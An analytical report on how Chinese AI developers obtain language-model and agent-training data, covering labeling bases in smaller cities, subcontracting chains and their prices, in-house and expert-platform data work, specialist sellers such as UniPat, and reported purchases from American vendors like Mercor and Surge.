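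Labeling for language models requires more education. Friday Harbor's *East Data, West Computing, and Descending Labor* (2026), a column from a University of Washington geography lab, lists ranking a model's answers, testing sensitive prompts and reviewing politically risky content among the jobs that have moved to smaller cities. At the Chongqing factory that Wu and colleagues visited in the winter of 2023–24, managers chose people for mathematics projects by their scores in the national university entrance exam. They also negotiated monthly salaries instead of piece rates, because each batch of language-model data needed so much rework. Medical labeling can require doctors. In 浙江日报's *大模型加速落地背后，数据标注竞争正在升级* (2026), a physician at a leading Hangzhou hospital compared the work to reading patients' records and scans again, this time to teach a model.

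### What the petabytes count

Officials measure the seven cities' output mainly by volume. A petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The first two rows below come from CAICT. The third comes from 高 (2025), *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, a report on the national data work conference. The last comes from 吴 and 刘 (2026), *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*, whose figures match those in Xinhua's English report.

| Date | Data labeled in the seven cities | Labeling workers | Models served |
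|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 17.3 petabytes | 58,000 | not given |
| Mid-2025 | not given (datasets built: over 29 petabytes) | not given | 163 |
| End of 2025 | Over 85 petabytes | not given | 260 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 119 petabytes | About 140,000 | not given |

Volume grew almost sevenfold in 15 months while the workforce grew by a factor of 2.4, so the total per worker rose from about 300 gigabytes to 850. Workers may have had more help from software. 浙江日报 reports that the leading Chinese labeling companies do only 10 to 30 percent of their work entirely by hand. The cities may also have taken on more video, or changed how they count. A change in counting is hard to dismiss given their earlier plans. Changsha had aimed for at least 2.5 petabytes in its main fields by 2026 and Hefei for 3 by the end of 2027, yet by June 2026 the average for the seven cities was already 17.

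Analysts could learn almost nothing about agents from even an accurate total, because video takes up far more space than the small files that make up agent tasks. An hour of ordinary high-definition video is about two gigabytes. A state-owned data company in Guizhou plans a million hours of data for robots within three years. That much video from a single camera would come to about two petabytes, and a robot usually has several cameras and other sensors.

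硅星人 reports that agent-training data sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan per record of a user's actions, so an order of 10,000 records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan. If each record took up five megabytes, the order would total 50 gigabytes, about as much as a day of that video. A thousand such orders would add less than 0.05% to the seven cities' total.

The number of models served is no more helpful, because the published figures don't name the models or define "served". A small program that finds cracks in steel may count the same as Alibaba's Qwen. The seven cities' 119 petabytes equal less than 8 percent of the volume of the datasets that China counted as high-quality at the same date. Zhang Xianghong, a member of the government's expert committee on data, said in June 2026 that workshop-style production was still the norm for these datasets, and that AI companies mostly collected data for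 their own use (环球网, in *张向宏:大力发展数据工厂*).

### The 5-million-yuan order

*大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, a Z Finance (2026) article on the data trade, traces one language-model order from a leading Beijing developer to the workers who filled it, crediting the reporting to 硅星人. The developer wanted 100,000 questions with answers in law, medicine and coding, and budgeted 50 yuan for each, or 5 million yuan (about $740,000) in all. The main contractor kept nearly 40 percent and passed the work to local data parks. The parks' subcontractors kept about half of what they received and divided the work among campus agents and people who run chat groups for part-time workers. Students at low-ranked colleges did the labeling in their dormitories.

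| Who receives the money | Yuan per item | Share of the developer's price | Total for 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | 50 | 100 percent | 5 million |
| Subcontractor in a local data park | 30 | 60 percent | 3 million |
| Campus agent or group organizer | 12 to 15 | 24 to 30 percent | 1.2 to 1.5 million |
| Student | 1.5 to 3 | 3 to 6 percent | 150,000 to 300,000 |

By these figures, middlemen kept at least 4.7 million of the 5 million yuan. The agents closest to the students took the largest percentage cut, 75 to 90 percent of what reached them. To earn 3,000 yuan a month, the basic full-time wage at the subcontractor Wu and colleagues visited, a student would have to finish 1,000 to 2,000 items. That is 45 to 90 legal, medical or coding questions a day, or roughly five to ten minutes each.

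Quality collapsed, according to Z Finance. The developer could usually check only 3 to 5 percent of the items, so the outsourcing firms prepared the first 5 percent of a delivery carefully and used scripts to fill in the rest. This would work only if the inspectors looked at the beginning of the file. A random sample of a few hundred items would have been mostly filler, and a developer spending 5 million yuan has an obvious reason to draw one. The account is also hard to reconcile with the wages, because students can hardly have earned piece rates on all 100,000 items if scripts produced 95,000 of them. Z Finance adds that buyers have since begun to train models with and without a supplier's data, and permanently drop suppliers whose data brings no improvement.

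The sourcing is weak. Z Finance presents the order as real but retells it second-hand and does not name the developer or the contractors. It places the subcontractors in Datong, Baoding "or" Pingdingshan, a city in Henan province. Someone who had followed a single contract would know which city it went to, so the story may combine several orders or describe a typical one.

The general pattern has better support than the exact prices. Wu and colleagues found brokerage firms whose customers had agreed not to ask where the work went. They also heard about freelance brokers in small cities in Henan and Hebei who kept finding cheaper places to send it. An analyst who learned which contractor a developer had hired would still not know who wrote the data, or whether a person wrote it.

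### Whether any base makes agent data

The 5-million-yuan order was for post-training data in the form of questions and answers. It did not involve agents, so there was no software to operate or sequence of steps to record. Z Finance argues that China's labeling centers left over from the self-driving years fail at demanding reasoning tasks. It says Chinese developers spent two years training their models on the output of stronger models, so these centers had little reason to learn harder work.

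CAICT's catalog of labeling work also suggests that the bases have little to do with agents. It covers text, images, speech, video, 3D laser scans for self-driving cars, and combined sensor data for robots, but has no entry for agent tasks, environments or verifiers. CAICT does describe experts ranking answers as part of reinforcement learning, and says that DeepSeek's methods, in which models generate much of the training data, reduce the need for traditional labeling. The catalog dates from August 2025, when the trade in agent-training data was younger, so it may miss newer work.

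Some of the most advanced labeling takes place in Hangzhou, which is not one of the seven cities. Its province, Zhejiang, named 19 pilot bases for "high-end" labeling in March 2026. 浙江日报 reports that many of the jobs in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, where 31 models are registered, including Alibaba's Qwen, involve ranking answers by human preference and labeling "chain-of-thought trajectories", a model's written-out reasoning. This is expert-reasoning work for post-training. It falls short of agent-training data because a chain of thought need not include any action in software.

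In June, Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, won a public tender to build a service platform for Yuhang's labeling industry, with a bid of 44.85 million yuan (about $6.6 million). The platform will provide shared tools for companies that need data and companies that label it. The contract is unusually visible, but it does not show which developers will buy the data or what they will train with it. The district hopes to attract at least ten companies within three years.

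A separate base in Hangzhou's Shangcheng district opened the same month. One company there had just hired more than 30 university graduates and still could not keep up with its orders. New staff in the city start at 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, compared with 3,000 to 4,000 elsewhere. Employers now want people who know physics or fine art. A labeler at another Zhejiang company scores AI-generated video for camera movement, lighting and whether objects obey the laws of physics. Labeling work in the province now goes well beyond drawing boxes around cars, but 浙江日报 does not describe any jobs building simulated workplaces.

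The bases probably supply little of the agent-training data that China's leading developers use. The developers do much of the skilled work themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said this year that half of the company's core researchers were labeling data. Outside experts who work part-time for data companies can earn 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, according to 投中网's *Kimi实习生开公司，估值快200亿了* (2026). An industry built on piece rates of a few yuan cannot afford to pay that much.

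The bases' percentage share cannot be calculated because the official figures do not separate types of data. A specialist data company could also hand the simpler parts of an agent order, such as recording people's clicks, to a labor firm in Datong, where officials would count the work as ordinary labeling.

The Chongqing factory worked for Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei and the ride-hailing company Didi at the same time, on jobs ranging from mathematics to writing dialogue in the style of cartoon characters. Finding a developer among a base's customers would therefore be weak evidence of an agent program.

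## How Chinese developers get agent-training data at home

China's AI developers have four domestic sources of agent-training data. Their own researchers build it, outside professionals write it on platforms the developers run, specialist data companies sell it, and AI models generate it. The leading developers combine these sources in different proportions. Only a purchase from a data company creates a contract between two firms, the kind of record an outside analyst would look for.

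Most accounts of this trade come from Chinese business reporters who do not name their sources. Many of those sources sell data, and sellers benefit if investors and rival developers believe that everyone is buying it.

### Made by the developer's own staff

In spring 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, visited most of China's leading AI developers. He had heard of American companies paying more than $10 million for a single reinforcement-learning environment and wanted to know whether Chinese developers bought the same products or had a similar industry at home. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026), he writes that researchers found the domestic data industry relatively poor and often thought it better to build environments and data themselves. They spent a good part of their time on environments, and large companies such as ByteDance and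 Alibaba also had in-house labeling teams.

This is the best first-hand account by a named foreigner, but Lambert summarizes private conversations without saying which company each remark came from. The developers he thanks by name include Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team, but not DeepSeek, ByteDance or Tencent. He noticed that Chinese researchers tended to treat the business side, including data sellers, as outside their job, so they would know what they had built themselves but perhaps not what their companies had bought.

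DeepSeek takes in-house work furthest, with half of its core researchers working on data. 新立场's *小红书挖人，阿里请专家，AI数据公司还有没有一线生机？* (2026), a Chinese business column, gives founder Liang Wenfeng's reasoning, citing the magazine 晚点. A company whose model design and data are each half as efficient as a rival's needs four times the computing power to get the same result. For a company short of chips, researchers' work on data substitutes for hardware. An unnamed insider told 硅星人 that nine-tenths of DeepSeek's researchers do data-related work. The insider may have counted more kinds of work, or a larger group of people, than Liang did.

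Chip shortages also free up staff to label data in-house, which requires no supplier or invoice. Z.ai built an internal labeling platform called 狂标 (roughly, "mad labeling"). Its language team and its multimodal team, which works on models that also handle images and sound, take turns using the computers, and 新立场 reports that the waiting team helps label data. 硅星人 describes the same practice at other developers.

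Even developers that run popular products may get little training data from their users' records. A product manager for an office agent told 新立场 that only a few records out of tens of thousands may be usable. A user's log may show that a report was finished, but it seldom shows which decisions mattered, where the user went wrong or why the result was right, so somebody has to add that information afterwards.

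Large companies also struggle to get their best people to work on data. An unnamed insider told Z Finance that ByteDance's video-generation team has excellent data because its leaders started early and did the work themselves. The insider said language-model teams had not done the same because researchers at many large internet companies win promotion with papers and new model designs, and find it hard to get credit for cleaning data.

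Several companies reorganized their data work in 2026. In August ByteDance made AI data a top-level department, on a par with its model research group Seed and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Alibaba presented four heads of data work at its cloud conference in September, one each for training data, expert networks, evaluation and robot data. Five days later Tencent put its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, in charge of its AI data department as well. Yao had argued in a 2025 essay, *The Second Half*, that progress would depend increasingly on how developers define tasks, build environments and design tests. These appointments are public and dated, unlike almost everything else about the trade, but the new departments also handle pre-training text, video and robot recordings. The appointments suggest that data has become a priority, but only Tencent's is backed by a published argument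 linking data work to agents.

### Written by experts on the developer's own platform

Developers need lawyers, accountants or doctors for work that their own staff cannot do, such as reviewing a merger contract. ByteDance recruits them through a platform called Xpert, and Alibaba through one called Siriser. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), which retells reporting by the magazine Rest of World, gives the pay as 100 to 500 yuan ($15 to $74) for a task that can take hours. Contributors show how they would build a proposal, judge a company's profitability, draft legal advice or assign work to a software agent. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the results commercially.

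Tencent opened a similar platform in November. It attracted lawyers and finance bloggers with 100 yuan for signing a contract and 200 yuan for a first task, according to 脑极体's *大厂集体开启AI兼职众包时代* (2026), a commentary on the recruiting drive. The platforms recruit people with master's degrees or doctorates for science questions, professional licenses for law and medicine, and accounting or investment qualifications for finance. They also invite food bloggers, voice actors and screenwriters to apply.

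A contributor designs a question from a real situation, writes out the solution, lists the points the question tests and the scoring criteria, and then uses those criteria to rank several answers from a model. A history graduate student told 脑极体 that one item took between 15 minutes and almost an hour. The scoring manual was about 60,000 Chinese characters long and covered dozens of situations. To check an answer for invented facts, contributors had to compare it with the reference material line by line.

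脑极体 gives a much wider range of pay than Novaknown, from 200 to 5,000 yuan a question, with most hourly rates between 150 and 500 yuan and a maximum of about 1,000. At those rates, a 200-yuan question would take roughly half an hour to an hour and a half, and a 5,000-yuan question would take a top expert at least five hours. Few contributors will get many of the expensive questions. 脑极体 cites research on expert gig work in which a few people at the top receive most of the good tasks.

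Running a platform takes a developer more work than hiring a contractor, but it has advantages. The company sets the standard and checks the work itself, instead of relying on a chain of subcontractors like the one that reportedly used scripts to fill a 5-million-yuan order. It pays by the item, which suits a business that may need law questions now and medical images two months later. It also builds a register of experts that records their qualifications and past performance. 新立场 reports that Alibaba announced in September that it would open 10,000 places for experts in medicine, advanced manufacturing and financial compliance. ByteDance has also looked for contributors abroad. Its Singapore job notice *Expert Community Analyst* describes building an "overseas expert ecosystem" for the Seed data team.

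These platforms produce tasks, rubrics and model solutions, which are parts of agent-training data. They do not produce the environment, because a lawyer cannot be expected to build a working copy of a contract-management system. The developer's engineers have to build or buy it. Much of the experts' output may therefore go into ordinary chatbot training. A platform's existence is weak evidence of an agent program, but a task in which an expert assigns work to an agent is much stronger.

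### Bought from specialist data companies

China's specialist data companies sell data that the platforms don't offer. The best-known is UniPat, founded in late 2025 by Li Kuan, who had worked on model training and training material for Alibaba's Qwen. Others include Humanlaya, which organizes a large network of experts; Copula Lab, started by former MiniMax employees; and 智能知识 ("Intelligent Knowledge"), one of the earlier entrants. They differ in emphasis but follow similar steps from order to delivery.

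A seller first has to find out what a developer wants. Several people in the trade told Z Finance that a data company's main advantage is a personal connection to whoever controls the developer's budget. Demand can shift monthly, for example from medical images to 3D space or live speech. A seller with a friend at the developer may hear of a change two weeks early and use the time to find experts, set up a simulated workplace and send samples. This account does not mention public tenders.

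The seller then needs software for the model to work in. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a public test that 硅星人 credits to UniPat, illustrates the method. It uses 23 open-source business systems that anyone can install, covering six fields that include software projects, finance, hospital administration and the supply chain of small food producers. Each system runs in a container, a sealed package of software that engineers can copy and restart. An agent receives a written instruction and operates the software through a browser, as an employee would. The test has 106 tasks and favors systems that work together, so that one task can require several of them.

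Newly installed business software contains no records. Where suitable public data was lacking, *SaaS-Bench* used language models to write fake but realistic records that fit each system's structure. This is cheap and avoids the privacy problems of real records, but the invented ones may be too neat, without the half-finished conversations and contradictory notes that fill a real company's files.

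Some sellers of agent-training data buy the files of failed companies. According to 硅星人, Humanlaya looks for bankrupt companies that had about 100 people at their peak. A company of that size presumably has enough departments and correspondence to make the records useful. The emails, chats and business records show how the company ran, but the seller must reconstruct the links between them inside simulated systems. A customer's complaint, for instance, might begin as an entry in a support system, lead to an argument among staff and end as a refund in the accounts. Without those links, a model can read about the refund but can't learn how staff arrived at it.

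Such files can be expensive. Google has bid $10 million for some of the internal data of Spirit, an American airline that stopped flying, according to 新立场, which notes that a buyer must still work out which records it may lawfully use. None of the Chinese reports gives a price for a Chinese company's files. Such records show what an employee did but rarely why, and they can't show whether a different decision would have worked better.

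Experts supply the reasons by writing the rubrics. UniPat's ExpertEval turns the judgments of doctors, lawyers and finance specialists into 3,213 cases, with an average of about 22 criteria each. Copula Lab is developing long financial tasks in Chinese, and experts supply the reference documents, the requirements for the finished office files and the scoring rules. 智能知识 finds its experts through a service called 一面千识 and uses Xpert Studio (not to be confused with ByteDance's Xpert) to set up tasks, distribute them and check the results. TalentsAI, another supplier, advertised for finance specialists on 1 December. Its notice, *金融AI训练师招聘* (2026), lists rubrics among the work and describes the customers only as leading model laboratories.

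Echo, a UniPat product, needs no expert graders. A model estimates the probability of future events, and training uses the actual outcome as the score. 虎嗅网's *前员工开的AI评测公司，阿里领投25亿美元估值* (2026) reports that in live trials four agents made money and the political forecasts had a win rate of 63.2 percent. It does not give the number of forecasts, so it is hard to say how much of this was luck.

The buyer has to judge the quality of the data at delivery. Z Finance describes staff looking through a batch by eye or trying it on a very small model. One developer may praise a batch that another finds useless, because the value of a task depends on what the model can already do. A supplier's reputation is therefore a poor guide to what a particular customer received.

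### What the data costs

Several unnamed people in the industry gave 硅星人 the prices that other Chinese reports now repeat. They put a record with a user's trajectory at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan and said a record of a whole piece of work, with every operation included, can reach about 10,000 yuan. Z Finance credits the same figures to 硅星人, so the two articles are one source for these prices.

| What the developer pays for | Reported price per item | Source |
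|---|---|---|
| Question and answer ordered through labor contractors | 50 yuan | Z Finance |
| Task on ByteDance's or Alibaba's expert platform | 100 to 500 yuan | Novaknown |
| Question on an expert platform, late 2026 | 200 to 5,000 yuan | 脑极体 |
| Record with a user's trajectory | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan | 硅星人 |
| Record of a complete piece of work | About 10,000 yuan | 硅星人 |

The platform prices are what the expert receives, while a specialist seller's price also covers software, checking and profit. The seller starts from what the expert would normally earn in the time the job takes, then adds the cost of organizing the workflow, writing the scoring rules, building the environment and finding errors. The top price of 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) falls within the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain found for most tasks in their interviews. This makes the Chinese figures more believable, though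 a recorded trajectory and a task with its own verifier are different products.

A seller cannot rely on one good dataset for continuing income. 硅星人 reports that a developer that buys 100,000 items may rework them into 300,000, and has no reason to pay for the same material again. Once a seller has delivered data on one branch of law, for example, the next order has to cover another. If the contract allows it, the seller can spread the cost by selling the same dataset to several developers. An analyst who found that dataset at one company would then learn little about that company's plans.

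### Investors, benchmarks and conflicts of interest

Investors value these firms far above their known sales. 虎嗅网 reported in September that Alibaba would lead a $300 million investment in UniPat at a $2.5 billion valuation, possibly joined by Tencent and the venture firm Sequoia China, but that the parties were still negotiating. In November 新立场 wrote that UniPat's valuation had already reached $2 billion to $3 billion, without mentioning whether the deal had closed. The same column reported that Humanlaya was valued at close to $1 billion, after investments from CDH, Sequoia China and Capital Today, and had a network of more than 100,000 experts. Humanlaya plans to spend 100 million yuan (about $15 million) on recruiting specialists in finance, medicine, industry and law, according to 钛媒体's *Humanlaya发布亿元专家招募计划，覆盖金融、医疗等领域*.

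An investment by Alibaba could drive other customers away from UniPat. Scale AI, one of the largest American labeling companies, faced this problem in 2025 after Meta bought 49 percent of it for about $14.3 billion. Google had reportedly planned to pay Scale around $200 million that year, and 新立场 reports that Google and other large customers changed their arrangements after the deal. Developers ordering tasks from UniPat would have to consider whether Alibaba might learn what the tasks were. Outside analysts could see the investment more easily than any order, but it would not show that Alibaba was a customer.

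UniPat both sells training data and publishes tests on which models compete. A data company's benchmark is partly an advertisement, because it shows possible buyers the company's skill, and low scores by models help sales. Z Finance quotes Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher, who asks who would buy a company's data if models already did well on its test. The article describes sellers that make tests unfairly hard by using a verifier that rejects correct solutions reached by another route, asking deliberately vague questions, or joining unrelated jobs into one long task. Some then sell practice material resembling the test. Z Finance does not accuse UniPat of this. A developer's sudden improvement on a data company's benchmark may mean that the developer bought the company's practice set.

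### Generated by models

A developer can also have models produce the tasks, the environment and the trajectories. Moonshot described this method in its July 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model. The team collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub and had models invent more than 20,000 others. It generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools and wrote tasks for them, each with a grading rubric. One model played the user, giving instructions and answering questions, while a simulator imitated the tools and kept track of what each action changed. Another model graded the trajectories against the rubrics, and Moonshot kept only those that passed. For coding, the team also used real sandboxes that ran the code.

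DeepSeek generates data on a similar scale. When it released V3.2 in December 2025, it announced training data that covered more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex instructions. The 85,000 include the coding tasks it drew from GitHub. A company that can do this has less need for outside suppliers of routine tool-use data. It still needs people for work that its own models do badly, because those models can't reliably grade that work.

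The other way to generate data is distillation from a stronger model, which Z Finance blames for the poor state of the domestic industry. It says distillation was quick and cheap and brought Chinese teams to 80 or 90 percent of the leading models' performance, so few companies paid to build networks of experts, simulated workplaces or rubrics. When foreign AI companies tightened access to their models in 2026, Chinese developers had large data budgets and too few reliable suppliers. Z Finance doesn't say how performance was measured, but its account fits what Lambert heard about the industry's weakness.

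Some data companies now sell data distilled from the strongest foreign or open models. They collect the models' long written reasoning in bulk, clean it, have people check a sample, and sell it to developers as advanced reasoning data. Developers want it to train on before reinforcement learning, because a model that has seen good reasoning succeeds more often in its first attempts. Z Finance, citing people in the industry, reports that this trade brought several sellers tens of millions of yuan in a few months, and in some cases over 100 million. The same people expect the trade to fade, because developers can generate such data themselves and the foreign companies are making collection harder.

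Su's account of small sellers is harsher. Apart from a few leading firms that hire experts, she writes, most startups sell almost entirely AI-generated data that someone checks only briefly before delivery. Recordings of a model using a browser or a computer cost them almost nothing to produce. Developers that pay 1,000 yuan for such a record may be buying something they could have made themselves for little more than the cost of electricity. An analyst who learned of the sale would have as much trouble as the buyer telling how the data was made, since an invoice for "agent trajectories" could cover a lawyer's work or the output of an American chatbot.

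ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told its Seed team at the end of July that the company would not distill competitors' models, 新立场 reports. Without distillation, ByteDance needs more data from its own staff, its experts and outside sellers.

### Which developers build and which buy

The only comparison of all the main developers' buying habits comes from one unnamed data seller, who spoke to 硅星人 for its November article. The right-hand column below includes the seller's remarks and 新立场's reporting on Z.ai and on ByteDance's purchases.

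| Developer | Data made or organized by the developer | Purchases from others |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Many researchers work on data; models generate environments | Has a special post for data purchasing |
| Moonshot | Models generate tools, tasks and trajectories | Seldom buys |
| MiniMax | – | Only recently began to set up a purchasing process |
| Z.ai | Own labeling platform; researchers label between training runs | Has had purchasing staff abroad since 2024 |
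| ByteDance | Labeling teams; Xpert | Bought more in 2026, including coding data and expert networks |
| Alibaba | Labeling teams; Siriser | Bought more in 2026 |
| Tencent | Expert platform since November | Bought more in 2026 |

"Seldom buys" may mean only that a developer seldom buys from this seller. DeepSeek, the developer best known for making its own data, also seems to want to buy data from others. The founder of an AI application with many user records told 硅星人 that a friend at DeepSeek advised him to stop making products and sell data instead. He was tempted by the prices that DeepSeek and other developers offered, although his company was already profitable. The seller's remark about Moonshot is consistent with the Kimi K2 report but conflicts with Kourabi and Patel's belief that Moonshot was a customer of Surge.

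The reports of heavier buying by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are compatible with what Lambert heard in the spring, because large companies can build their most important environments themselves and still buy whatever else is available. They also have reasons to buy that have little to do with quality. A person who has long handled data purchasing for leading developers told Z Finance that some data comes with copyright or privacy problems, and that using an outside seller puts some distance between those problems and the developer. The same person said that companies approved large budgets for chips and data at the start of the year, but the best chips were hard to get, and managers reasoned that extra data could hardly make the results worse. If that is right, a jump in spending at one of these companies could be a sign of an unspent budget.

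Not all of the spending is for agents, either. According to 新立场, ByteDance mainly buys data for world models, original film footage, coding data and expert networks. Only the last two are likely to be used to train agents, and both have other uses. Suppliers told the column that ByteDance spends three to four times as much as its peers on world-model data.

An order with a known subject would be more informative. A post-training researcher told 硅星人 about a team that had divided its model's skills into a tree of more than twenty basic abilities and eighty or ninety fields of work. The team added data branch by branch and checked which abilities improved. Other developers told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can bring a model to a fairly high level in a narrow field. The developer can then merge the result into its main model. If most developers work like this, an order for tax-accounting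 tasks probably means the developer's model is weak at tax accounting and the company wants to fix this within months.

### How large the domestic market is

Z Finance puts Chinese developers' core annual budget for advanced data at between just over 1 billion and 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. It doesn't name a source or define "advanced", so the figure is best treated as an insider's guess. According to 新立场, the American company Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026 alone, two to four times the Chinese estimate for a whole year. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

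Other figures suggest that the guess is the right order of magnitude, or somewhat low. Speechocean (海天瑞声), an older listed company that sells speech, image and text data, had revenue of 192 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Its customers include Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance as well as foreign companies. Humanlaya's recruitment plan alone would equal 5 to 10 percent of the estimated budget. If several sellers have earned up to 100 million yuan from distilled reasoning, that trade may also account for a large part of the budget.

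UniPat's reported valuation, about 17 billion yuan, is at least eight times the entire estimated budget. Z Finance interprets such valuations as a bet that spending will surge next year. The sales figures behind them may also be unreliable. 硅星人 heard that some data companies count income from Polymarket, an online betting market, as revenue, and that some sellers promise shares to people who can influence a developer's purchases.

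If an order of 10,000 trajectories costs 10 to 30 million yuan, the estimated budget would pay for between 35 and 200 orders a year, split among perhaps a dozen buyers.

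## Agent-training data bought from American companies

Chinese developers also buy training data from the American companies that supply OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of what outsiders know about this trade comes from two press investigations and one analysts' report, all published in 2026. Together they identify sellers, buyers and, in one case, the product. Chinese reporters have seldom uncovered such details about sales within China.

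Forbes published the first investigation, by Anna Tong, on 5 August. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published the second on 11 November. *The $500M Side Door*, from the AI newsletter Roko's Basilisk, retells the Forbes findings company by company, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) compares the two investigations. Kourabi and Patel wrote the analysts' report for SemiAnalysis in January.

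### What Forbes learned about buyers and sellers

At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, sales teams from the big American data companies met Chinese developers with lists of what they wanted to buy, as well as the usual American customers they had expected. According to Roko's Basilisk, Tencent's list included data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

Such a list is nearly ideal evidence for an outside analyst because it shows, before training begins, which subjects a developer wants its models to learn. But it records only a request, and no reported sale matches it.

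Forbes also reported that Mercor earned about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers and had hired an engagement manager for the region. It reported that AfterQuery, another, younger seller of expert-made data, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, had traveled to China to meet executives at AI developers. Mercor declined to comment, and the other two companies said they do not disclose their customers. None of them denied selling to China, and they had no legal reason to, since American export rules cover advanced chips but not this kind of data.

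Forbes also described messages that pointed to purchase arrangements between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what Alibaba was buying.

### Where the $500 million figure comes from

The most quoted figure in the Forbes investigation is that the six largest Chinese developers spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the data business gave Forbes the figure and attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives know their own budgets but can only estimate their rivals', and the entrepreneurs benefit if investors believe the Chinese market is large.

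Later writers have repeated the number without adding evidence for it. King (2026) credited it to Forbes in a New York Post story, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*. In September, Dagher (2026) changed it to "over $500 million" in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare.

The figures for individual companies allow a rough check of the Forbes total. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) reports that Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026. Two percent of a single quarter's revenue would be about $6 million to $8 million, or roughly $30 million a year. Adding AfterQuery's $50 million gives about $80 million, a sixth of the Forbes total.

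The remaining $420 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller companies, or from AfterQuery if its Chinese sales are well above the reported minimum. Surge is big enough to account for much of it, since Z Finance cites a Forbes estimate that Surge's 2024 revenue was about $1.2 billion. But China would then make up a large part of Surge's business, and nobody has published evidence of that. The $500 million figure may be too high, or it may include a lot of ordinary labeling by companies that neither investigation examined.

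The total certainly covers more than agent-training data, but Forbes, ChinaTalk and SemiAnalysis gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments. Even a tenth of the money would buy between 25,000 and 250,000 agent tasks at the usual prices that Barber and Denain collected. The low end matches the number of GitHub coding tasks that DeepSeek used to train V3.2.

### Environments for Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

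ChinaTalk connected nine companies with work for Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied by company, and ChinaTalk cautioned that the list does not show that all nine sold reinforcement-learning environments. In its most specific finding, ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba such environments for software engineering.

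This fits the messages Forbes described three months earlier, and together the two reports make this the best-supported case of a sale of agent-training data to a Chinese developer. The reports may not be independent, since the same person could have given material to both outlets.

Alibaba's purchase of coding tasks is a little surprising, because these are the easiest kind for a developer to make itself, with an automated pipeline that reuses old bug fixes. Alibaba may have wanted harder or longer tasks than such a pipeline produces, or wanted them sooner. Forbes reported that ready-made data can save Chinese developers time they would otherwise spend testing training methods.

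In a guide dated 1 September, Mercor described how its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to post-train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 16.11 to 27.29 percent. At the usual price per task, the training set would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million, a small sum for such a gain.

The guide is weak evidence of a sale, however. Alibaba let anyone download its earlier Qwen flagship models, so Mercor could have run the experiment without Alibaba's involvement to advertise to any developer that uses Qwen.

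SemiAnalysis made a bolder claim with less support. Kourabi and Patel wrote that they believed Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to them "played a huge part" in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, two models from late 2025. They cited no documents or named witnesses for the sales. A sale to Z.ai is more plausible because, according to a Chinese data seller, the company has had purchasing staff abroad since 2024. The same seller said Moonshot seldom buys, which is evidence against a sale there.

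| Seller | Buyer | What changed hands | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Alibaba | Software-engineering environments | Data reviewed by ChinaTalk; messages described by Forbes |
| Surge AI | Moonshot and Z.ai | Reinforcement-learning environments | Stated belief of Kourabi and Patel |
| AfterQuery | Chinese customers, not named | Not specified | Revenue figure in Forbes |
| Not known | Tencent | Nothing confirmed; Tencent asked for finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI | Request list described by Forbes |

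No one has shown a sale of environments for cybersecurity or biology. ChinaTalk's investigation of the reported sales raised both as fields where training data could help attackers as well as defenders. It also warned against treating coding work as a substitute for cybersecurity work, because a model trained to repair software does not necessarily learn to break into it. The closest evidence of such a sale is Tencent's request for cybersecurity data, which could be for defending networks.

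Even a confirmed purchase may reveal less about the Chinese buyer than it seems to. Forbes described standardized datasets that vendors offer to several buyers, and ChinaTalk reported that vendors may adapt or reuse environments. Roko's Basilisk explains that a vendor develops its methods on custom projects for OpenAI or Anthropic, then uses them to make a standard package that it can sell many times. A Chinese developer that buys the package is choosing an existing product, so the contents reflect what American developers wanted a few months earlier more than what the Chinese developer wants. A custom order would be far more informative, but the published accounts describe none in detail.

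### Why American sellers leave traces

An American data company that sells to China has to do things that outsiders can notice. It sends salespeople to conferences and executives to Beijing, hires managers for the region, and shows investors where its revenue comes from when it raises money. Mercor's half-year revenue became public because The Information obtained its fundraising documents. The Information also reported that Mercor plans to open an Asia office. That office will need local staff, and its job advertisements may show which languages and fields its customers want.

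Accusations by competitors are another source of information. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two rival data companies, publicly attacked Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Rivals hear about one another's deals from shared customers and former employees, but they also want the business, so an analyst should treat their accusations as leads to check.

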